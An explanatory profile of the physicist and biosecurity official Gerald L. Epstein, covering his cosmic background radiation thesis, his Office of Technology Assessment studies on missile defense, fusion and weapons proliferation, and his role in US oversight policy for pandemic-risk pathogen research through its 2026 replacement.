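# Gerald L. Epstein: physicist, technology assessment analyst and US biosecurity official

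## Who is Gerald Epstein, and what posts has he held?

Gerald L. Epstein is a physicist who has worked on science and national security since 1983, first for the US Congress and later for the White House, the Department of Homeland Security, universities and research institutes. He is not the economist Gerald A. Epstein. His early subjects included missile defense, antisatellite weapons, fusion energy and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He has since concentrated on how governments should oversee biological research that could cause serious harm.

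That later work is the main reason for interest in his career. At the end of 2024, a government committee had to evaluate experiments that would make certain pathogens deadlier or more transmissible before they could receive federal money. The committee's framework was a 2017 policy called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024) traced it partly to guidance that Epstein helped write.

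Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release when people work with biological agents. Biosecurity means preventing the theft or deliberate misuse of such agents and of the related knowledge and tools. *Dual use and gain-of-function research* gives as examples two accidents, the escape of smallpox from a British laboratory in 1978 and an anthrax leak from a Soviet site a year later. Both were failures of biosafety, whereas theft of the smallpox would have been a failure of biosecurity.

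Epstein has worked on "dual use" in both senses of the term. In defense policy, it describes technology with civilian and military applications. In the life sciences, it describes work that can lead to benefit or to harm, which is the sense used in *Balancing Innovation and Safety*. Dual-use research of concern is a narrower US policy category for legitimate life science research whose results could be misapplied to cause serious harm. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, though in policy debates the phrase usually refers to making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. Epstein and his co-authors use "bioresponsibility" to mean the safe, secure and ethical conduct of life science research as a whole, as in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025).

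### Posts since 1983

The most complete biography comes from the National Defense University, his last government employer. The table is based on it and adds details from the other biographies discussed below.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1989 | Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), US Congress | Analyst and study director; no formal title in the biographies |
| 1989–1991 | Kennedy School of Government, Harvard University | Director of a project on civil and military technologies |
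| 1991–1995 | OTA | Directed a study on the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction |
| 1996–2001 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | In the last year, Assistant Director for National Security, jointly with a post as Senior Director for Science and Technology on the National Security Council staff |
| 2001–2003 | Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Defense Department | Research Staff Member |
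| 2003–2009 | Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank | Senior Fellow for Science and Security |
| 2009–2012 | American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | Director, Center for Science, Technology, and Security Policy |
| 2012–2018 | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Deputy Assistant Secretary for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Policy |
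| March 2016–2018 | OSTP, on detail from DHS | Assistant Director for Biosecurity and Emerging Technologies |
| July 2018–April 2023 | Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, National Defense University | Distinguished Research Fellow |
| After April 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Contributing Scholar |
| By February 2024 | RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization | Advisory position; later Senior Scientist (Adjunct) |

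OTA produced technology assessments for Congress, analyzing what a technology could do, what effects it might have and what policy options existed. Congress closed the agency in 1995. OSTP advises the president on science and coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for security and foreign policy, and its staff prepares decisions and tracks how agencies carry them out.

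A "detail" is a temporary loan of an employee to another agency, during which the employee keeps their position at the home agency. Epstein therefore remained a deputy assistant secretary at DHS during his second period at the White House. That period began in March 2016, according to an older Hertz Foundation biography, *Jerry Epstein, PhD*.

In the final year of his first five-year period at the White House, Epstein held a joint appointment, with a senior title on both the science policy staff and the national security staff. The biographies give no title for the years before it. Many of his subjects in the joint post concerned both staffs. Physics Today's *Epstein is the new director of AAAS's center* (2009) listed them: technologies against terrorism, the protection of critical infrastructure, chemical and biological arms control, missile defense, strategic arms control, the upkeep of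 the nuclear weapon stockpile, export controls and emergency telecommunications. Biology was a small part of this work.

After 2001 he worked outside government for just over a decade. The Institute for Defense Analyses assigned him to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. According to Physics Today, he worked at CSIS on biological weapons threats, preparing the country for a biological attack, and tensions between scientists and the security community.

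The record is least exact for the years since Epstein retired from the National Defense University, which the Hertz Foundation's *Gerald Epstein, PhD* dates to April 2023. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gerald L. Epstein, PhD* has him joining the center after he retired but gives no date. No biography gives a start date for RAND either. In February 2024, *Gerald L. Epstein*, a biography from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, listed RAND among his advisory positions. By April 2025, Brookings (2025) was introducing him at an event on biosafety and pandemic preparedness as an adjunct senior scientist at RAND. Epstein (2025) also gave RAND as his affiliation that June in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

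The best evidence for his posts in late 2026 is the newer Hertz Foundation profile, which was online in July 2026. It lists him as an adjunct senior scientist at RAND, with advisory positions at the Johns Hopkins center, the Government Accountability Office (the audit agency of Congress) and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. AFCEA and Johns Hopkins both described him as a current member of the Board on Life Sciences of the National Academies, the private body that advises the US government on science. The Hertz Foundation, however, listed the board among the panels on which he "has served". His term has probably ended, but that wording is not conclusive.

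### Teaching, honors and committees

Epstein created and taught a course on arms control and nonproliferation at Princeton University, and one on science, technology and homeland security at Georgetown University, where he was an adjunct professor while at CSIS. The American Physical Society made him a fellow in 1994, and he is also a fellow of AAAS. He has sat on the editorial boards of *Health Security* and *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology*.

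Epstein served on a National Academies panel on biological threats and on the committees that produced three National Academies reports: *Beyond Fortress America* (2009), on security controls over science; *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020); and *Leveraging the Future Research and Development Ecosystem for the Intelligence Community* (2022). He also belonged to a group of biology experts that advised the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

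### Training in physics

Epstein earned bachelor's degrees in physics and electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Hertz Foundation made him a fellow in 1978 and paid for his graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. Most biographies mention only a doctorate from Berkeley, but the National Academies' *Speaker Biographies* (2021) also lists a master's degree. Biographies also differ on whether the doctorate was in physics or astrophysics, but this matters little because his thesis was an astrophysical measurement that depended on building a very sensitive radio receiver.

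Its subject was the cosmic background radiation, a faint microwave glow that comes from every direction. The early universe was a hot plasma in which matter and radiation shared one temperature. When the plasma cooled to about 4,000 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), atoms formed and the radiation began to travel freely. The expansion of the universe has since cooled the radiation to about 2.7 kelvins.

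The radiation has almost the same temperature everywhere. In the older big bang models this was hard to explain, because light from opposite sides of the sky comes from regions that had never been in contact. Physicists therefore looked for small departures from uniformity, or anisotropies. The simplest is a dipole, in which one side of the sky is slightly warmer and the opposite side slightly cooler. An observer moving through perfectly uniform radiation would see exactly that. At a speed *v* far below the speed of light *c*, the temperature at an angle θ from the direction of motion is

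T(θ) = T(1 + (v/c) cos θ),

so the size of the dipole gives the speed. A quadrupole is a more complicated pattern, which repeats twice around the sky. It could come from a universe that expands unevenly, or from very long gravitational waves. By 1981 several experiments had found a dipole of about 3 millikelvins (thousandths of a degree), and two groups had also reported a quadrupole.

Epstein (1983), in *Measurement of the Large-Scale Anisotropy of the Cosmic Background Radiation*, set out to measure both patterns at 90 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3 millimeters. The Milky Way also emits microwaves, which can be mistaken for structure in the background. These come from fast electrons and ionized hydrogen at lower frequencies and from dust at higher ones, and the total is low near 90 gigahertz. That frequency also falls between two bands where oxygen absorbs strongly. Air at ground level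 would still have overwhelmed the signal, so a balloon carried the instrument to nearly 30 kilometers.

The receiver, cooled to 4 kelvins by liquid helium, compared two patches of sky 90 degrees apart. A spinning metal wheel switched its view between them about 23 times a second. The wheel added a false signal of about 200 millikelvins, far more than the few millikelvins under study. Rotating the whole gondola every minute or two corrected for this. Each half turn swapped the two patches, so a real difference in the sky changed sign while an error inside the apparatus stayed the same.

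Interference from a telemetry transmitter badly affected the first of the four flights, in July 1981. The next two, from Texas in November 1981 and April 1982, produced the data for the thesis. The fourth, from Brazil in November 1982, worked through the night, but then the four explosive bolts that should have released the gondola failed. The balloon drifted out of range with the data cassette on board. Searches and a reward of 450,000 cruzeiros failed to recover it.

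Epstein obtained a dipole of 3.48 ± 0.24 millikelvins from the Texas flights. Dividing that by 2.7 kelvins gives a *v/c* of about 0.0013, which puts the sun's speed at 387 ± 25 kilometers per second relative to the background radiation. Most of the uncertainty came from calibrating the receiver. A Princeton experiment at 24.5 gigahertz found a similar dipole. This supported attributing the dipole to the sun's motion, because motion through radiation at a single temperature should produce the same temperature difference at every frequency.

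He found no significant quadrupole, and put an upper limit on it of 0.27 millikelvins at 90% confidence, about one part in ten thousand of the radiation's temperature. The loss in Brazil left him without the southern data he needed to separate one of the quadrupole's five components from the dipole, because both Texas flights had scanned the sky from the same latitude. He had to assume that the missing component was about as strong as the average of the other four.

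Lubin, Epstein and Smoot published the first account of the experiment in *3-mm Anisotropy Measurement and the Quadrupole Component in the Cosmic Background Radiation* (1983). Philip Lubin had directed the project, and George Smoot was another of Epstein's teachers at Berkeley. The three reported that the instrument could detect the dipole in a single rotation of the gondola, and they disagreed with recent quadrupole claims. The Princeton group, which had made one of those claims, withdrew it in a paper published at the same time. The agreement between two independent balloon experiments made a strong case against a quadrupole of the reported size.

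Epstein also co-authored *A map of the cosmic background radiation at 3 millimeters* (Lubin, Villela and colleagues, 1985). By then he had changed careers. His thesis is dated December 1983, and he started work at the Office of Technology Assessment that same year.

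## What did he study at the Office of Technology Assessment and Harvard?

Nearly everything Epstein wrote for Congress began with a request from one of its committees. OTA's governing board of senators and representatives from both parties decided which requests to take on, and a small staff team did the work. The conservative Heritage Foundation wrote in *Reassessing the Office of Technology* that the agency produced 15 to 20 reports a year in the 1980s. Each took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000 on average. The board had to approve a full report before its release.

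As project director of *Starpower* (1987), the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) fusion study, Epstein ran a team of one fellow analyst, Dina Washburn, and several outside contractors. An advisory panel of 18 included managers of fusion laboratories, an economist, the head of a consumer energy group and a vice president of Merrill Lynch. OTA also held three workshops and sent drafts to several dozen outside reviewers. The panel members criticized the work but did not have to endorse it, and OTA took sole responsibility for the result.

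OTA usually gave Congress a set of options with the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to the members. This suited an agency that worked for both parties, but readers of a long report might not learn which option its authors would choose.

### Satellites and missile defense

Epstein's earliest OTA publication came from a two-day workshop on antisatellite weapons in January 1984. Senator Larry Pressler, who had requested the workshop, complained in *'Star Wars'*, an article for The Christian Science Monitor, that the country was "rushing ahead without a full understanding" of an arms race in space. The proceedings, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Workshop on Arms Control in Space* (1984), list Epstein as rapporteur, the person who writes up the discussion, but his publication list at the National Defense University gives his role as project director.

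The participants agreed on many of the technical points. No treaty could remove every means of attacking a satellite, because some systems built for other purposes, such as long-range missiles, could also attack one. A ban on testing would still make it very hard for either side to develop an advanced weapon that it could trust.

Supporters judged a treaty by whether it would make American satellites safer, while opponents judged it by whether the United States would gain or lose relative to the Soviet Union. By the opponents' standard, a treaty that made American satellites safer could still be a bad one if it helped the Soviet Union more.

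The workshop also connected antisatellite weapons with missile defense. Satellites are much easier to destroy than warheads, so even a poor missile defense could threaten them. Missile defense was by then a major national debate. In 1983, President Reagan had called for defenses that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon had set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to research them. OTA's board ordered a full study in March 1984, and a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter was one starting point.

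Thomas Karas directed that study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). Epstein wrote the chapter on alternative research programs, two appendices, and large parts of the executive summary and of the chapters on nuclear strategy and technology.

OTA concluded that no defense could assure the survival of the American population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. Protecting missile silos was more realistic, and the technology for it was reasonably well developed. A defense that stops only some warheads still helps protect silos because it forces an attacker to use more warheads against each one, whereas even one warhead that gets through may destroy a city.

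Much of the argument concerned the "cost-exchange ratio", which compares the cost of adding some defense with the cost of the extra offense needed to cancel it. If defense were cheaper, the Soviet Union would have a reason to stop adding missiles and negotiate; otherwise, it could build more. Even a favorable ratio would not help if the basic system cost too much to deploy. OTA found that nobody could yet estimate the cost realistically, although the research program alone was due to spend about $33 billion in its first six years.

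Critics also feared that a partly effective defense would make war more likely. It would work better against the weakened retaliation of a country already under attack than against a full first strike, so in a crisis each side might see an advantage in firing first. OTA took this risk seriously but did not claim to know whether it would arise, because that depended on the weapons each side built.

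### Fusion energy

Epstein was the project director and principal author of *Starpower*, a report on fusion energy. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and promised a nearly unlimited fuel supply without carbon dioxide emissions. Research funding rose more than tenfold in the 1970s. By 1987 it had fallen to about half its peak, adjusted for inflation, even though the science had gone well. OTA attributed the decline to budget deficits and a loss of public urgency about energy.

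The report set out four paths:

- With substantially more money, the United States could finish its research program alone and judge fusion's commercial potential early in the next century.
- With moderately more money, it might reach the same point, perhaps somewhat later, by working with Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union more closely than ever before.
- With the same money or less, and no such partnership, it would have to scale back its goals and wait longer for an answer.
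- If it stopped, other countries would probably continue, and restarting later would be difficult.

OTA expected it to take at least 20 years to learn whether a prototype commercial fusion reactor was possible or desirable, and at least 30 to demonstrate one. The Los Angeles Times combined these estimates in *The Nation* (1987), reporting that scientists needed 30 years to find out whether fusion could fulfill its promise.

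At a House hearing that autumn, the Department of Energy and OTA both said that pursuing fusion alone would cost the United States too much, as Porro reported in *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, US Told*. In *Starpower*, a review named after the report, Stephen Dean called the study impressive and well written. Dean was not independent of the study, since he had taken part in one of its workshops and led Fusion Power Associates, one of its contractors.

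### Defense technology and *Beyond Spinoff*

By the late 1980s the Senate Armed Services Committee was worried about the technology behind American weapons. The United States relied on better equipment to offset Soviet advantages, but new systems took years to reach the field and sometimes did not work once there. The Office of Technology Assessment responded with *Holding the Edge* (1989), a study that Alan Shaw directed. Epstein contributed the chapter on delay, "Lab to Field: Why So Long?" He also wrote three appendices for the second volume (1990), on the Pentagon's system for buying equipment, earlier studies of how long purchases took, and the stages a purchase had to pass through.

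*Holding the Edge* mainly criticized how the Pentagon managed research and early development. The Pentagon was spending about $9 billion a year on this work, but the military services and defense agencies planned most of it separately. The Office of the Secretary of Defense either lacked the power to set priorities among them or did not use it. Government laboratories had trouble hiring and keeping good scientists. More of the best technology was coming from civilian companies in a world market, and the Pentagon was poorly placed to use it.

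Epstein pursued this last problem at Harvard. He wrote *Beyond Spinoff: Military and Commercial Technologies in a Changing World* (1992) with John Alic, Lewis Branscomb, Harvey Brooks and Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense. "Spinoff" is the movement of technology from military projects into civilian products. For decades after the Second World War, the United States relied on it in place of a civilian technology policy. The government paid for defense research and assumed that industry would benefit.

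The five authors argued that this assumption no longer held. Spinoff had never been as automatic or cheap as people supposed, and in fields such as electronics, commercial firms had moved ahead of military suppliers. Special accounting rules and military specifications also kept military and commercial production apart, often within the same company. The authors wanted the Pentagon to draw much more on commercial industry, and the government to support civilian technology for its own sake, without presenting it as defense.

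The first proposal is limited because, as *Holding the Edge* had already made clear, some military technology is of little interest to commercial firms, so the Pentagon will always have to pay for it. The second faces the standard objection to industrial policy, which is that an agency supporting civilian technology may back the wrong firms or keep failing projects alive. Unlike a defense agency, it is not the customer for what it funds, so it lacks that way of finding out whether the product works.

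### Comparing weapons of mass destruction

Epstein's last major OTA project also centered on technology with both civilian and military uses, but the problem was now how to keep it from spreading. Two Senate committees had asked how the United States could strengthen its policies against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Epstein directed the study, with Karas and Jonathan Tucker as his fellow analysts. Their advisers included the biologists Joshua Lederberg and Matthew Meselson.

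The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) questioned whether nuclear, chemical and biological weapons belong in one category. Nuclear weapons destroy buildings as well as people, and shelter gives little protection near the explosion. Masks and protective clothing can greatly reduce deaths from chemical and biological weapons if people have warning. Weight for weight, chemical weapons are so much less lethal than the other two that OTA doubted whether "mass destruction" was the right term for them. Biological weapons could in principle kill as many people as nuclear ones, but they act slowly and unpredictably, which makes them hard to use on a battlefield.

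To show the differences in scale, the team estimated how many people would die in attacks on a city. In one comparison, they considered a single aircraft carrying either 1,000 kilograms of the nerve agent sarin or 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, in three kinds of weather.

| Weather | Deaths from sarin | Deaths from anthrax |
|---|---|---|
| Least lethal case | 300–700 | 130,000–460,000 |
| Middle case | 400–800 | 420,000–1,400,000 |
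| Most lethal case | 3,000–8,000 | 1,000,000–3,000,000 |

The method was simple. A model of how the agent would spread gave the area in which at least half of the unprotected people would receive a fatal dose. The team assumed that survivors inside this area would roughly equal deaths outside it, so they could multiply the whole area by the number of people living there:

deaths = lethal area × people per square kilometer.

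In the middle case, the lethal area for anthrax was 140 square kilometers, which gives 420,000 deaths at 3,000 people per square kilometer and 1.4 million at 10,000. That is about 18 times the estimate for a nuclear bomb the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, which had a lethal area of 7.8 square kilometers and would kill an estimated 23,000 to 80,000 people. The estimate for a one-megaton hydrogen bomb was higher than both, at 570,000 to 1.9 million deaths.

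Within each weather case, the low and high figures for anthrax differ only because the team assumed a thinly or densely populated city, so these ranges are not margins of error. Weather changes the anthrax estimate by another factor of about seven, and the sarin estimate by a factor of about ten. For all the figures in the table, the team also assumed highly efficient delivery against unprotected people. OTA called its assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that the chemical and biological agents might kill far fewer people under conditions less favorable to the attacker.

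The fatal dose is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the report, OTA cited animal tests suggesting that anthrax could be 100,000 times as potent as nerve agent by weight. The middle case in the table implies a ratio of only 10,000 to 18,000. Both figures support the conclusion that anthrax is far deadlier than sarin, but they differ too much for a precise forecast.

The nuclear estimate is better supported because OTA could check it against Hiroshima, where it put the actual death toll at about 68,000, within its calculated range. It had no comparable event for checking the anthrax figures, because there was little documented experience of biological weapons in war. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a biological attack could be as deadly as a nuclear one, but it doesn't reliably predict how many people a particular attack would kill.

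### Acquiring and controlling the weapons

Ranking the weapons by how hard they are to obtain gives a different order. For a nuclear program, the greatest obstacle was getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. OTA estimated that the cheapest open program, making one bomb a year without international controls, would cost about $200 million. A larger, secret program could cost 10 to 50 times as much. A substantial chemical arsenal would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and a large biological one perhaps less than $10 million.

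Detection followed the same pattern. Plants that make nuclear material have distinctive features that inspectors can recognize. Inspectors can find traces of chemical weapons, but they first have to identify the right factory and get into it. Biological weapons work is even harder to detect, because the sites can be small, the equipment has ordinary civilian uses, and a government can describe an offensive program as defensive research.

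Export controls could therefore do most against nuclear weapons and least against biological ones. Poorer countries also needed much of the same chemical and biological technology for health and economic development, so OTA thought its spread might be worth encouraging. Controls could make weapons programs more expensive and delay them. In the long run, the most effective measure was convincing governments that they were better off without the weapons.

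That hope had some basis. Using public sources, OTA counted only 14 countries widely believed to have or be seeking such weapons, far fewer than could have built them. US officials cited a figure of more than 25, but it also covered delivery systems.

### The closure of OTA

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. OTA, which cost about $22 million a year, was an easy target for cuts. Its opponents argued that its studies often arrived too late to affect a vote, and that other congressional agencies, the National Academies or universities could do the work. Some conservatives had distrusted the agency since its skeptical reports on missile defense.

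The Office of Technology Assessment's defenders, who came from both parties, replied that Congress needed technical advisers who answered to it rather than to the executive branch or industry, and that a single study could save more than the agency's annual budget. In *The OTA Legacy*, the electronic archive it left behind, the agency described its reports as widely recognized for being nonpartisan, objective and thorough.

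The complaint about speed had some merit, since a two-year study could outlive the Congress that requested it. The claim that others could do the same work was weaker, because the National Academies also produced careful studies but did not work under a board of sitting members of Congress. OTA closed at the end of September 1995 after Congress stopped funding it, though Congress never repealed the law that created it.

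## How did he come to help write US rules on pandemic-risk research?

Epstein began turning to biology soon after he left the White House in 2001. That December he published "Controlling Biological Warfare Threats", an article in *Critical Reviews in Microbiology* on possible tensions between researchers, industry and the national security community. For example, controls on the civilian equipment discussed in his 1993 OTA study also affect legitimate scientists and companies.

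Over the next few years the government began to treat this as a separate policy problem. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Statement for the Record*, Gerald Parker (2024) traced US policy on dual-use research to a 2004 National Research Council report. The council listed seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or a treatment ineffective, that nobody should perform without a compelling reason and strict oversight. In 2005 the White House set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose recommendations Epstein would later use.

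Epstein was by then at CSIS, whose Commission on Scientific Communication and National Security issued two reports in 2005. The June report covered security controls on scientific information and the conduct of research, and the October report covered foreign scientists' access to the United States. The National Defense University includes both in his publication list but does not describe his role. It also lists an April 2005 CSIS report he wrote on the global evolution of dual-use biotechnology.

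### Controlling DNA synthesis

His most detailed work on biology in this period was a 20-month study of how to govern the manufacture of DNA. The resulting report, *Synthetic Genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007), described a technology that was quickly becoming cheaper and easier to use. Epstein wrote it with Michele Garfinkel and Robert Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute and Drew Endy of MIT. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for the work, and 14 other experts advised the team.

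A scientist who wanted a gene, or the whole genome of a virus, could order it from a company and receive it in six to eight weeks. The paper reported at least 45 such companies, 24 of them in the United States. A scientist could also buy short strands, called oligonucleotides, or make them on a benchtop machine, and then join them together. Secondhand machines were for sale on eBay.

The authors therefore looked for places where a government could intervene, and found three.

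| Point of control | Options |
|---|---|
| Companies that sell DNA | Screen orders with approved software; have a biosafety officer verify customers; do both; keep records of customers and orders |
| Owners of DNA synthesizers | Register machines; license owners; also require a license to buy chemicals and services |
| Users and their institutions | Teach the risks at universities; write a safety manual; share best practices; widen the reviews by institutional biosafety committees, either alone, with a national advisory group or with stronger enforcement |

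There were 17 options in all, counting the four company options separately for firms selling whole genes and firms selling short strands. For security, laboratory safety and the environment, the authors judged how well each option would prevent incidents and help people respond to them. They also considered whether the option would impede research, what it would cost, whether it would work without further study, and whether it would promote useful applications.

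They showed the results as circles, with more of the circle filled in for better performance. A reader could see that one option did better than another on a given goal, but not by how much, so it made no sense to add up the scores. They did not recommend any of the options. They offered sample combinations, from modest to aggressive, and left the choice to policymakers with different values and tolerance for risk. Epstein had worked the same way at OTA.

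In the Venter Institute's press release, Epstein said the options would reduce risks "without imposing undue burdens on researchers, industry, or government". The ETC Group, a critic of new biotechnologies, objected that synthetic biologists should not set the options for governing their own field. It wanted a broad public debate first, and no release of synthetic organisms into the environment until strong rules existed.

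The objection had some merit, since two of the study's authors worked for an institute with a stake in the technology. The study also assumed that synthesis would go ahead and examined how to make it safer. Its 17 options did not include the policy preferred by people who doubted that synthesis should go ahead.

### From AAAS to Homeland Security

When Epstein moved to AAAS in 2009, he said he wanted security policy to have "the best scientific and technical input", Physics Today reported. His article "Preventing Biological Weapon Development Through the Governance of Life Science Research" appeared in March 2012. The same month, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern, which required agencies to review research they funded. A companion policy gave institutions similar duties in 2014. According to Parker, these policies covered only 15 pathogens and toxins,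 and only experiments in seven categories drawn from the 2004 report.

Epstein joined DHS in 2012. The public record of his work there gives his title but does not describe particular decisions. The National Defense University lists no publications by him dated between 2012 and 2020.

A roster of the NSABB from the time of its dispute over avian flu papers lists Epstein as the ex officio member for DHS, meaning that he held the seat because of his government post. The same roster lists Parker for the Defense Department.

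The dispute concerned experiments to make the H5N1 avian flu virus spread between mammals through the air. Critics feared that terrorists could use the findings. Two papers appeared after a delay, and researchers observed a moratorium of about a year. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a special review for funding such work, as described in Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Releases Framework for Funding H5N1 Research* (2013). The roster does not show what part Epstein played in these events.

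### The 2017 guidance

The 2013 review covered a single virus. A series of well-publicized safety lapses at leading American laboratories in 2014 led to a wider policy. That October, the government paused funding for selected gain-of-function experiments on influenza viruses and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause was to last until it had a policy for judging new proposals.

Epstein told Undark that the government had asked the NSABB for recommendations, the National Academy of Sciences had held two symposia, and a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had extensively analyzed the risks and benefits. The board delivered its report in May 2016, two months after Epstein arrived at OSTP. He said he relied largely on the board's recommendations when he worked on the guidance.

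OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) came out on January 9, 2017. It defined a potential pandemic pathogen by two tests, and a pathogen had to meet both:

- It is "likely highly transmissible" and likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people.
- It is "likely highly virulent" and likely to cause significant illness or death.

An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The definition applied to the end product, so a flu virus that kills people but rarely passes between them would count if an experiment made it spread easily. Pathogens found in nature did not count, however dangerous they were. OSTP also exempted vaccine development and production, and surveillance such as collecting and sequencing samples.

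This definition is the part Epstein says he took verbatim from the board. He regarded it as a technical question for scientists, who had to judge whether it captured the experiments people worried about and was narrow enough not to hold back other research. But OSTP dropped the board's label for such work, "gain-of-function research of concern", and referred instead to creating, transferring or using enhanced pathogens.

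OSTP adapted its criteria for approving a project from the board's as well. A project had to meet all eight:

- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No safer method would answer the same question equally well.
- The researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
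- They will communicate the results responsibly.
- The funding arrangement allows for oversight throughout the project.
- The work is ethically justifiable.

OSTP gave no formula for weighing benefits against risks, so reviewers had to judge each case. If safeguards could not reduce the risk enough, an agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their publications, classify the project or refuse to fund it.

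The guidance did not bind agencies and came with no extra money. An agency could lift its own funding pause by adopting a suitable review process, but only HHS did so, according to Parker. OSTP also planned to consider extending oversight to research without federal funding, a subject Epstein took up after he left government.

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* put the guidance into practice in December 2017 and ended the three-year pause. A funding agency such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first checked a proposal's scientific merit. If the agency "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a department-level group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, security, law and ethics. The group could recommend funding, funding with conditions, or rejection, and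 the agency then decided.

OSTP had encouraged departments to keep reviewers independent of the office that wanted to fund the work. HHS did this for the review itself, but the funding agency still chose which proposals to refer, so reviewers never saw those it failed to recognize as covered.

### Four reviews in seven years

Epstein counted four projects that went through the review between 2017 and 2024. He told Undark that this was far fewer than he had expected. He contrasted that number with a recent survey in which 10 to 20 percent of biosafety officers said their institutions did such research.

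He did not name the survey, but his description fits one for which he had been a peer reviewer, which ran from March 8 to April 10, 2024. The researchers contacted 1,096 people: members of the main professional association for biosafety, and the contacts that institutions had registered with NIH for their biosafety committees. About half responded, and 520 remained after the researchers removed those outside the United States.

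One question was whether the respondent's workplace conducted research that "may generate" enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Sixty-three people said yes, 254 said no, 44 did not know and 159 gave no answer. The yes answers make up 12 percent of the whole sample, or 20 percent of those who said yes or no, which matches Epstein's range. The yes answers came from at least 49 institutions.

Epstein saw two possible explanations. Biosafety officers might have misunderstood which research the policy covered, or many researchers might be doing covered work without knowing that it needed review. He did not know which was right, but thought it important to find out.

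The survey's wording gives some support to the more reassuring explanation, because research that "may generate" such a pathogen is a broader category than research reasonably anticipated to do so. The survey paper also suggested that some of the work may have fallen outside the policy because it had no federal funding. More than a third of the people who reported such research worked for private organizations. Neither point rules out missed cases. To settle the matter, someone would have to examine individual projects, because the survey collected only opinions about whole institutions.

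Undark's interviewer told Epstein that researchers who had been through the review found it excessively slow and opaque. He replied that he had not been inside the process but could imagine this was true. He argued that careful review was appropriate for such consequential experiments, as long as it focused on the ones that mattered. He would welcome a faster process that gave the same scrutiny.

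This is a reasonable defense of taking time, but not of opacity. Parker said the policy had lacked detailed instructions for researchers and agencies, expected timelines, public criteria for identifying covered projects, transparency and money. He thought some of these gaps might help explain why agencies had referred only three projects between 2017 and 2019. The Government Accountability Office's *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023) had also called for better oversight.

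### The policies that replaced it

In May 2024 OSTP issued a single policy to replace both the P3CO guidance and the two older policies on dual-use research. It was 36 pages long, compared with six for the 2017 guidance, and came with 85 pages of instructions. It kept a separate category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and extended the rules on dual-use research from 15 agents to all 68 select agents and most other high-risk pathogens. Parker called it a step in the right direction but said its effect would depend on how well agencies carried it out.

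The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also required agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research".

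The deadline passed in September without a new policy (Reason, 2025). That autumn, in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, David Gillum (2025), the lead author of the biosafety survey, criticized the order for leaving key terms undefined and providing no resources. He wrote that some researchers were abandoning promising work or taking it abroad, while others were writing vague grant proposals to avoid review.

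On July 20, 2026, OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) formally replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies, including the guidance Epstein had helped write. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect and recreating an extinct pathogen.

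HHS had used almost the same seven outcomes in its 2017 framework, but only to identify proposals that needed extra care in review. They are now grounds for refusing funding, and they apply to any harmful biological agent, whether or not it could cause a pandemic. In 2017, work that disrupted immunity called for extra care only if it had no clinical or agricultural justification. The new definition omits that qualification, although OSTP tells reviewers to weigh the value of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. Purely computational research is still allowed unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern".

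The new policy also changes the purpose of review. Under P3CO, reviewers could approve creating an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified the risks. Now a single independent body for the whole government reviews borderline proposals to make sure they do not fall under the ban.

Some provisions address problems that arose under P3CO. The new body should normally finish a review within 90 days. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare their work is not covered, which could help answer Epstein's question about missed projects. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

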